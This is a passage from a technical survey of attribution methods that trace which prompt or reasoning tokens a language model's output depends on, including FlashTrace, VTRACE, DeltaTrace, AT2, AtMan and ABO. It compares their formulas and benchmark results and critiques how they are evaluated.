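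FlashTrace then passes importance back in hops. It first scores the answer, which gives a distribution $w^{(0)}$ over the prompt and the reasoning. In the next hop, the target is the sum of the reasoning tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its score from $w^{(0)}$. This gives a new distribution $w^{(1)}$. If $\rho_k$ is the share of $w^{(k)}$ on the reasoning, the final prompt scores are

$$w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots$$

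In the example with $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first distribution gives each prompt token 0.05 and the reasoning 0.9. If scoring a span gave exactly the weighted average of its tokens' rows, one hop would raise the prompt scores to 0.30 and 0.28, and a second would raise them to 0.678 and 0.322. With one hop, FlashTrace therefore misses the same long path as CAGE's formula for a single token. Pan and colleagues use one hop in their main experiments because they found that more hops brought no benefit.

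### What the hops add

The closest comparison is with Information Flow Routes, which uses the same measure of contribution but scores each answer token separately and averages the results. The table shows both methods on Qwen3-8B. Recall is again based on the top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens, and lower RISE and MAS are better:

| Task | Recall, Routes | Recall, FlashTrace | RISE, Routes | RISE, FlashTrace | MAS, Routes | MAS, FlashTrace |
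|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the values of two keys | 47% | 48% | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| Follow a chain of 4 variables | 25% | 76% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Follow a chain of 10 variables | 16% | 51% | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| HotpotQA | 27% | 38% | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| MorehopQA | – | – | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.490 | 0.446 |

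In the chain tasks, the prompt contains assignments such as $X_1 = 5$ and $X_2 = X_1$, scattered through other text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH contains competition problems.

FlashTrace tripled recall on the chains, but its deletion scores there were about the same as those of Information Flow Routes. This may be because deleting a single assignment breaks the chain, so a method that finds one link can do almost as well in a deletion test as a method that finds them all. FlashTrace had worse MAS scores than Information Flow Routes on six of the eleven tasks with planted evidence.

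The deletion tests also favour FlashTrace because they measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while the other methods explain only the answer. FlashTrace's hop gives credit to tokens that influenced the reasoning, so its scores explain more of what the tests measure. Such a mismatch can have a large effect. On programming exercises, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.013 when it explained all the generated code, while Information Flow Routes had 0.710 when it explained only the last line.

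Pan and colleagues also varied the number of hops on MorehopQA:

| Hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper reports that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these differences are tiny, and RISE gets slightly worse. The hop moved importance from the reasoning to the prompt but barely improved the ranking of the prompt tokens. FlashTrace without any hops already beat Information Flow Routes on this dataset (0.127 against 0.146), so nearly all of its advantage there comes from scoring the answer as a span. The hop may matter more for the variable chains, which this comparison did not cover.

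A slower version gives better evidence that tracing through the reasoning helps. It applies Information Flow Routes to each reasoning token separately and passes the importance back token by token. On MorehopQA, this re-attribution improved the RISE of Information Flow Routes from 0.146 to 0.116 and its MAS from 0.228 to 0.193. FlashTrace took a fraction of the time, but its RISE was 10% worse than the slower version's, so merging the reasoning into one target seems to lose much of the benefit of re-attribution.

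FlashTrace kept its lead over Information Flow Routes with longer prompts and when the test included wrong answers. On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens, its RISE was 0.025, against 0.040 for Information Flow Routes. Pan and colleagues also describe two ways the method fails. If many tokens each contribute a little, none of them may reach the top of the ranking, and formatting or connecting words can receive more importance than their meaning justifies. In such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to where the important tokens are.

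### Images

For models that reason about images, an attribution method must also divide importance between image patches and words. *Tracing the Evidence* finds that existing methods give nearly all their top scores to text, often to answer options and punctuation. Its method, VTRACE, scores every pair of tokens, sums over all paths and then adjusts the balance between image and text.

The pairwise score uses $f(x_j)$ minus its average over all input tokens of the same kind, image or text. This removes what all patches or all words have in common. If $\tilde f_j$ is the result and $\Delta_i$ is the vector that the attention block adds to position $i$, the direct score is

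$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, \tilde f^h_j \cdot \Delta_i\big)}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$ and adds up the paths:

$$R = \gamma \widehat W + \gamma^2 \widehat W^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

This resembles CAGE's formula, but the rows don't sum to 1, so VTRACE does not conserve importance. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of long paths. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a three-step path contributes one eighth of the product of its entries. A token's score includes the paths that pass through it as well as those that start from it, so an input token can rank highly because it relays information from earlier input.

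To balance image and text, VTRACE masks the image alone, the text alone, and then both together, and measures how much the response's log-probability falls each time. It then divides the joint effect into two Shapley values. Suppose masking the image lowers the log-probability by 2, masking the text lowers it by 6, and masking both lowers it by 10. The image's value is (2 + 10 − 6) / 2 = 3 and the text's is (6 + 10 − 2) / 2 = 7. In this case, VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that they make up 30% of the total. The scaling changes how image patches rank against words but keeps the patches in the same order.

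In one example, an officer's cap was the key evidence for the answer. Direct scores ranked the relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and including all paths raised it to 2nd.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had better RISE values than all seven other methods, including FlashTrace and AttnLRP. When the tests ranked image and text together, it improved insertion by 7.1% on average and deletion by 18.0%. The balancing step should help here, because it uses the same quantity as the tests, the likelihood of the response. But removing this step made only a small difference. These are averages over the benchmarks (higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion):

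| Version | Image, insertion | Image, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |

The indirect paths matter most. However, $W$ measures what passes between positions, and each position already contains information from earlier ones, so summing over paths corrects for mixing inside the model as well as for influence through the generated text. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

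Tracing through the reasoning isn't always an advantage. On VisualPuzzles, a benchmark that requires little outside knowledge, attention rollout scored higher than FlashTrace when the test inserted only image patches (0.525 against 0.510), and AttnLRP scored higher still (0.531). On deletion, where lower is better, FlashTrace (0.358) beat rollout (0.380) but lost to AttnLRP (0.324). VTRACE was best on both insertion (0.557) and deletion (0.309).

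*Tracing the Evidence* also used the scores in training, to decide how strongly to reinforce each generated token. With this method, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged 65.3% accuracy over eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0% under ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores seem to contain useful information about the reasoning, but the gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence that they are faithful.

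### Conversations with many turns

An AI agent may call tools, summarise the results and act on the summary several turns later. In an example from *Tokengeist*, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The agent based this claim on an earlier turn, where it combined the customer's health problem with an insurance field in a booking record and decided that the customer was eligible. Direct scores instead point to the tool result confirming the cancellation, which contains no information about insurance.

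The method in *Tokengeist* builds a graph of turns, working backwards from the claim:

1. It scores the sentences in all earlier turns with a base method and gives each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. It selects the three highest-scoring turns.
3. At a user or system message, it stops. At a tool result, it goes directly to the turn in which the model called the tool. At a turn written by the model, it repeats the process for the whole turn, up to eight steps from the claim.
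4. It removes links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

This method identifies which turns a claim depends on, but it doesn't give each turn a share of the importance. Unlike CAGE, it doesn't multiply scores along paths.

The accompanying benchmark has reference graphs for 3,970 claims in 685 conversations, which come from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. The tests compare the method's graphs with the reference graphs for 3,592 of these claims. The other claims served to choose the method's settings. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged attention as the base method:

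| Dataset and method | F1 on links | F1 on turns | Recall of sources | F1 on passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, direct scores | 39.5 | 43.9 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| ConFETTI, re-attribution | 73.0 | 82.7 | 94.1 | 48.2 |
| TauBench, direct scores | 20.6 | 23.8 | 16.0 | 5.2 |
| TauBench, re-attribution | 55.0 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 35.8 |

The method usually finds the right turn but often misses the right passage within it. Re-attribution helps most when a claim depends on its source indirectly, through other turns. It raised F1 on links for these claims from under 35% to 70%.

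Some of the improvement comes from the fixed link between a tool result and the call that produced it, which requires no attribution. Adding only this link to direct scores accounted for a third to a half of the gain in F1 on links. But it raised the recall of sources on TauBench by at most 4 points, while tracing back through the turns added 33 to 71 points.

These results show that the method can reconstruct how information passed through a conversation, but they are weaker evidence of what the model relied on. Language models produced the reference graphs from the conversation text, and people checked only a small sample. Text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached 80.7% recall on ConFETTI and 76.5% on TauBench as the base method. It did much worse on links (37.4% and 14.7%), so attention contributes information about the steps in between.

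The TauBench conversations also came from GPT-4.1, while smaller open models supplied the attention weights, so those weights can't show what happened inside GPT-4.1. In a further experiment, the open models wrote the replies themselves, and re-attribution again did better than direct scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on TauBench, F1 on links rose from 32.1% to 58.7%. This experiment kept only the claims whose whole reference path survived in the new conversation, so it may have favoured easier cases.

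### Whether influence multiplies along a path

CAGE scores a path by multiplying the weights along it, which is correct in a linear system. If one unit of $p$ adds 3 to $g$, and one unit of $g$ adds 2 to the answer, then one unit of $p$ adds 6 to the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and don't claim that the model computes this way. They defend the assumption of linearity by noting that many attribution methods, including rollout, also rely on linear approximations.

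The product can be misleading for generated text because the prompt may influence one aspect of a sentence while the answer depends on another. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 red pens and 4 blue ones and asks for a formal tone. The model writes "One observes that the total is 7" and then answers "7". If the request for a formal tone has 40% of the importance for the sentence, and the sentence has all the importance for the answer, the request gets a score of 0.4, even though the answer would have been 7 in any tone.

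Smaller units reduce this problem. If we score tokens, the final "7" depends mostly on the first "7", which depends on the "3" and the "4". The request mostly influences words such as "One observes". But CAGE's experiments used sentences as units, and *Tokengeist* explains whole turns after the first step, even if the claim depends on only one number from a turn.

The problem may affect one of CAGE's examples. The model had to list some of the claims in its prompt, and CAGE was used to explain the second and third items. CAGE also gave importance to the claim behind the first item, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. But the product would also give importance to that claim if the second item depended on the first only for the list's format. Replacing the claim and letting the model write a new list would help to distinguish these explanations.

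Dividing each row by its sum also assumes that everything the model writes comes from the text before it. If the model recalls a date from its training, the raw scores of all earlier tokens may be close to zero. CAGE still scales them up to sum to 1, so it passes the date's full importance to the prompt.

The deletion tests for CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE can't show whether influence multiplies, because they keep the original response fixed. The FlashTrace and VTRACE tests also score the reasoning, so a method would get credit for ranking the request for a formal tone highly even though the answer didn't depend on it.

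### What discarding negative scores costs

All four methods pass back only positive scores. They therefore can't show that a prompt token made the answer less likely, and they can also give inaccurate scores to the tokens that made it more likely.

In the example with $p_1$ and $p_2$, suppose the answer's raw score for $g_1$ were −0.2 instead of 0.2. CAGE would set it to zero and rescale the rest of the row, giving final scores of 0.62 for $p_1$ and 0.38 for $p_2$. If we kept the sign and did not rescale, the direct path through $g_1$ would subtract 0.18 from $p_1$ and only 0.02 from $p_2$, giving scores of 0.318 and 0.282. The clear lead that CAGE gives $p_1$ mostly disappears once we count the negative effect through $g_1$.

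Two negative steps can also combine to produce a positive effect. A warning in the prompt may make a wrong intermediate result less likely, and that result would have made the correct answer less likely. The warning then supports the correct answer along this path, but CAGE removes both steps.

Walker and Ewetz argue that passing on negative scores makes the totals unstable. In one of their examples, the signs flipped repeatedly and the values grew until only an unrelated sentence seemed important. They also tested the choice on 100 MorehopQA questions (lower is better):

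| Model and scores passed on | Leave-one-out, RISE | Leave-one-out, MAS | Attention × IG, RISE | Attention × IG, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, positive, rows sum to 1 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.351 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-8B, positive, not rescaled | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.346 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, positive and negative, not rescaled | 0.214 | 0.332 | 0.354 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-14B, positive, rows sum to 1 | 0.139 | 0.179 | 0.332 | 0.433 |
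| Qwen3-14B, positive, not rescaled | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.332 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-14B, positive and negative, not rescaled | 0.180 | 0.254 | – | 0.433 |

Dropping the negative scores changed RISE by less than 0.01. It had a larger effect on MAS in one case, lowering the score from 0.254 to 0.205 with leave-one-out on the 14B model. Rescaling the rows mattered more with leave-one-out, but made the results slightly worse with Integrated Gradients (IG) on the 8B model. The paper's claim that relaxing either rule consistently reduces performance is therefore too strong.

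The experiment also doesn't test an obvious alternative, which is to keep the signs and divide each row by the sum of its absolute values. Every path's weight would then lie between −1 and 1, and the totals could not explode. Opposing paths could still cancel, but that would be correct if one part of the reasoning supported the answer and another counted against it.

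## Dividing the measured effect of masking among tokens

CAGE rescales each row of scores to sum to 1, so it gives a prompt full importance even if the model would have written the same response without it. Other methods first mask part of the prompt and measure how much the target changes. They then either divide the change among the masked tokens or fit scores that predict it.

### Integrated Gradients on a single product

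Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the real input. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the reference to 0.6 in the real input, while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8.

The slope of the product with respect to the weight is the value, and the slope with respect to the value is the weight. Along the line, the value averages 2 and the weight averages 0.4. Each factor's share is its own change multiplied by the other factor's average. Slopes from only one end of the line give the wrong total:

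| Slopes taken from | Share of the weight | Share of the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real input | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Reference | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average over the line | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.6 |

For a whole transformer, Integrated Gradients has to estimate the averages by running the model at many points along the line. These points blend real and reference embeddings and don't correspond to any text.

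### How DeltaTrace uses two runs

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, runs the model only at the two ends. One run reads the real prompt $x_1$. The other reads a reference prompt $x_0$, in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the tokens under study. Both runs read the same stored response, and the target $F$ is its log-probability. The change to divide is

$$\Delta F = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

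DeltaTrace then works backwards from $\Delta F$ as ordinary backpropagation would, but replaces each derivative with a slope calculated from both runs. For a product of a weight $a$ and a value $v$, the slopes are the averages of the two runs, written with bars:

$$\Delta(av) = \bar v\, \Delta a + \bar a\, \Delta v$$

This is the bottom row of the table above. For an activation function, the slope is the change in output divided by the change in input. If a ReLU neuron's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so the slope is 3/4. The derivative at the real input is 1, which would give an output change of 4 instead of 3.

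The softmax needs its own rule because raising one attention weight lowers the others. If a token's weight is $a_i$ in the real run and $a'_i$ in the reference run, DeltaTrace uses

$$u_i = c_i\left(g_i - \frac{\sum_k c_k g_k}{\sum_k c_k}\right), \qquad c_i = \frac{a_i - a'_i}{\ln(a_i / a'_i)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the target with respect to the weight, and $u_i$ is its slope with respect to the corresponding attention score. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 0 in both the reference and the real input. Their attention scores are both 0 in the reference, and 1 and 0 in the real input, so the head's output rises from 2 to 2.92. The formula gives the first score a slope of 0.92, and since that score rose by 1, it gets the whole increase. AttnLRP lost more than a third of the relevance on this head because it is designed to attribute the full output of 2.92 instead of the rise of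 0.92.

At the input, each token's score is its effective slope $m_{e_i}$ multiplied by the change in its embedding $e_i$:

$$A_i = m_{e_i} \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

The scores can be negative, and the score of a sentence is simply the sum of its tokens' scores.

Generated tokens always score zero because their embeddings are the same in both runs. Their internal vectors differ because the prompt differs, and DeltaTrace passes these differences back to the prompt. Importance therefore doesn't stay on the generated text, but the target has to include the reasoning. In the pen example, masking the prompt hardly changes the probability of the final "7", so a target with only that token leaves almost nothing to divide. The generated "3" and "4" become much less likely, so the prompt tokens get credit if the target covers the whole response.

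### What an exact total leaves open

Scores can add up to the right total but still divide it badly. DeltaTrace splits each product equally between the two possible orders of change, so its scores depend on how the network groups its multiplications. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the reference is all zeros. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, DeltaTrace gives shares of 6, 6 and 12, the same as AttnLRP's equal split. Integrated Gradients gives 8 to each input regardless of the grouping. The objection that You and colleagues raised against AttnLRP therefore also applies to DeltaTrace.

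Like DecompX and LRP, DeltaTrace can miss opposing contributions. If two tokens add 3 and −4 to a ReLU neuron whose input is 0 in the reference, the output is 0 in both runs and neither token gets any credit through that neuron. A second reference that masks only the token adding −4 would reveal the effect.

### DeltaTrace in deletion and retrieval tests

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace. Among the five older methods, Information Flow Routes had the best RISE on every task, so the table shows only that method alongside FlashTrace and DeltaTrace. Lower RISE and higher recall are better:

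| Task | RISE, Routes | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Values of 4 keys | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Values of 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| 2 values of one key | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53% | 78% |
| 4 values of one key | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 49% | 57% |
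| 8 values of one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Chains of 2 variables | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 72% | 94% |
| Chain of 4 variables | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 68% | 71% |
| Chain of 6 variables | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 82% | 95% |
| Chain of 10 variables | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.028 | – | – |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

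Recall covers the top-scoring 10% of tokens, except on the chains of 6 and 10 variables, where it covers the top 20% and 30%, respectively. FlashTrace used three hops for recall and one for RISE.

DeltaTrace has the best RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. Its largest gains over FlashTrace in RISE are on MATH and on retrieving eight values of one key. On some tasks its lead is tiny. For example, on the chain of four variables it scores 0.1013, while Information Flow Routes scores 0.1018.

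FlashTrace has the best RISE on all three tasks with several keys. With eight keys, DeltaTrace falls to fourth place on both RISE and MAS, so its deletions don't hurt the response fastest, but it still finds more of the planted evidence than the other six methods. Its recall of that evidence is 14%, only slightly better than the 10% expected from a random ranking, and every other method is below 10%.

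On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues instead counted the questions for which a method selected every supporting sentence within 30% of the passage. DeltaTrace did so for 85.4% of questions, FlashTrace for 75% and AttnLRP for 87.5%. There were only 48 questions, so DeltaTrace and AttnLRP differ by one question.

The comparison with FlashTrace is the fairest, because both methods take the reasoning into account. The RISE figures for the other five methods appear to come from the FlashTrace paper, where those methods explained only the answer.

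Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with layers called Gated DeltaNet. These layers update a running memory instead of comparing every pair of positions. DeltaTrace carries slopes back through each memory update and averages two calculations, with the roles of the real and reference runs swapped between them. It had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. FlashTrace again had the better RISE on the three tasks with several keys and, narrowly, on the longest variable chain (0.154 to 0.156). On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace selected every supporting sentence for 95.8% of the questions, against 58.3% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues did not test the other five methods on this model.

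### The same mask in the method and the test

The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses in its reference prompt. Once the test has masked every eligible token, the prompt is identical to the reference that DeltaTrace uses when it explains the whole response. DeltaTrace's scores therefore sum to the full drop that the test measures, before the test rescales it. FlashTrace computes its scores without using the masked prompt.

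This gives DeltaTrace an advantage of unknown size. Liang and colleagues don't discuss it or repeat the test with another replacement. Knowing the total drop also isn't enough to determine which tokens to rank first, as DeltaTrace's losses on the tasks with several keys show.

The recall results are better evidence because they involve no masking during the test. DeltaTrace had higher recall than FlashTrace on all ten retrieval and variable tasks with both models. So the shared mask can't be the only reason for DeltaTrace's good results, but the deletion scores probably overstate its lead.

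### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

DeltaTrace learns from one masked prompt in which everything under study is missing. ContextCite, the earlier method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, runs the model on many prompts with random parts missing. Each source, such as a sentence, has a 50% chance of being removed. ContextCite then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

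Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_i$ is the source's attribution score. The linear model predicts the log-odds of the original response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than its probability $p$, because a linear model's output can fall below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, also penalises the total size of the weights. This pushes most of them to zero, which suits responses that depend on only a few sources, and it allows a useful fit with fewer runs than sources.

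Random removal handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. Suppose "capital" and "France" are separate sources and the quantity to predict is again either 8 or 0. If we ignore the penalty and try all four combinations, the fit gives:

| When the output is 8 | Leave-one-out | Fitted weights | Constant $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are present | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 | −2 |
| At least one is present | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 2 |

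In the second case, the fitted model gives both words credit because the other word is already missing from some of the runs used to fit it. Each word's credit shrinks as the number of copies grows. If any one of five sources is enough, a source matters only when the other four are missing, so each gets a weight of just 0.5.

The linear model isn't exact in either case. In the first, it predicts 6 when both words are present and 2 when only one is, but the true values are 8 and 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score to measure how good such approximations are. This score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities over a new set of random removals. It tests the scores of arbitrary groups of sources, while a deletion test removes sources in only one order.

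### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every response. AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, learns from random removals once and then scores new responses from their attention weights. Its score for source $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a^{\ell h}_i$$

where $a^{\ell h}_i$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ start out equal, which is the same as averaging the heads. Training then adjusts them so that the scores predict the effects of 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples. The coefficients are specific to one language model but apply to any prompt.

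Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. In four, the task was to find the parts of a document behind a response from Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-3.5-mini. In the other two, it was to find the parts of the reasoning behind a final answer from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured the linear datamodeling score and the fall in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources.

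AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient size, and did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each example. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the same kind of task as the test. AT2 also scored whole sentences well, though it had learned only from removing single tokens.

The heads that mattered followed no common pattern across the three models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread across the network. A fixed rule such as "use the middle layers" would therefore not replace the training.

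AT2 scores also helped in a practical test. HotpotQA gives the model several passages, only two of which are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the question again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

Like DeltaTrace, AT2 has an advantage in its tests because it learns to predict the effect of blocking attention to some tokens, and the tests also measure influence by blocking tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that blocking attention turned most film reviews into unnatural input for the instruction-tuned model they tested, so AT2 may partly learn how models react to such input. The better answers on HotpotQA are somewhat reassuring because that test gives the model ordinary passages.

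AT2 also doesn't move importance from a position to the tokens whose information it contains. Training can only favour heads whose weights happen to fall on the right positions.

### Turning attention down

Deleting or masking a token changes the text that the model reads. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the text unchanged and weakens the attention to one token at a time. It multiplies every attention score for that token by $1 - f$ in all heads and layers, before the softmax. The paper sets $f = 0.9$, which shrinks the scores to a tenth. The token's importance is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the target.

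For example, given "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model predicts "fries" with a cross-entropy of 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. AtMan weakens each word in turn, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2. A negative $f$ strengthens a token instead. Deiseroth and colleagues used this on a prompt that mentions both soccer and math to steer the continuation towards one subject or the other.

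Like leave-one-out, weakening one patch at a time misses redundant information, which is common in images because one object covers many patches. AtMan therefore also weakens patches whose embeddings point in a similar direction to the chosen patch's. In a picture of a panda, it can weaken much of the animal at once.

Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a factor between 0 and 1 raises it. AtMan can therefore strengthen a token it is meant to suppress. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and −2, so that the second has a weight of 0.018. Multiplying the second score by 0.1 gives −0.2, and the token's weight rises to 0.10. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score would always lower the weight.

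### Learning how much to turn it up

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adds to the attention scores instead of multiplying them. Each input token $i$ has one bias $\alpha_i$, which applies in every head and layer. ABO looks for biases that make the target token $y$ as likely as possible, with a penalty on large ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

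The function $\sigma$ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The learned biases are the attribution scores.

The idea came from prompts with three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", where the model tended to choose the first. As Zhang and colleagues raised the bias on the second message, the probability of "Vin" grew from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer switched. They first tried a separate bias for every head and layer, but this made the optimisation unstable and did not improve the scores.

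As written, the formula doesn't fully determine the scores. Adding a constant to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output, so lowering all the biases by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged and always reduces the penalty. The result must therefore depend partly on where the optimisation starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues report that ABO's results vary between runs, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

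Unlike a removal test, ABO finds tokens that would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more, and these need not be the tokens it relied on. In one of the paper's examples, a model solving a word problem overlooked "remaining" in "25% of the remaining" students and answered 55%. With extra attention on that word, it gave the correct answer, 60%, even though the word had little influence on its original answer.

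Zhang and colleagues repeated this on 50 problems that the model had misread, and extra attention fixed 45 of them. The experiment shows that attention can correct misreadings, but it doesn't test ABO's scores, because the researchers chose the words by hand. They don't report how often extra attention on other words would have helped.

### The needle-in-a-haystack stress test

Zhang and colleagues also built a stress test for seven existing methods. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and asked for the password. Because the names are invented, the model can't know the answer from training. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. These are the percentages for prompts of different lengths (higher is better):

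| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
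| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

TDD applies the model's output layer to its internal vectors, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values. The seventh existing method was attention rollout, which appears only in the paper's plot. Much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

The figures support a milder conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' claim that the existing methods collapse on long prompts. A longer prompt has more irrelevant tokens, so their total score grows even if each one keeps the same tiny score. With 1,000 tokens, the relevant parts make up 7.5% of Llama's prompt and get 21.2% of AT2's total score, so the average relevant token scores 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one. This ratio rises to 3.7 with 4,000 tokens. For Mistral, it rises from 3.3 to 8.2 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. AT2 doesn't get worse at separating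 relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, though gradient sizes do on Llama, where the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2.

The hit ratio still matters when adding up scores over whole passages, because thousands of small errors can outweigh the evidence. But it favours ABO, whose penalty is meant to produce scores near zero for most tokens. A method could raise its hit ratio by squaring its scores, without changing their order.

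A pruning test depends only on the order in which a method ranks tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether models could still answer multiple-choice questions about the documents. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B scored 81.7% with ABO, 81.2% with AT2 and 79.6% with the size of the gradient, so the choice of method hardly mattered. With 95% removed, it scored 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with the size of the gradient. ABO seems to be better at finding the few most important tokens, while most methods can identify text that the model doesn't need.

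The scores can also guide edits to a prompt. On prompts known to provoke toxic responses from Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues blanked out the tokens that each method linked to toxic words. This lowered the average toxicity score of the responses from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2.

### Adding curvature

A gradient can be close to zero even when masking a token would change the output a lot. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond by adding curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. HETA's score for token $i$ is

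$$s_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a version of attention rollout that also takes the length of the value vectors into account. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the target's log-probability around the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures the effect of masking the token as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after masking. This divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and positive otherwise.

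HETA multiplies the effect of masking each token by a rollout weight, rather than dividing a measured effect among tokens as DeltaTrace does. A token with a small weight therefore gets a low score even if masking it changes the prediction completely. The scores have no meaningful total and are never negative.

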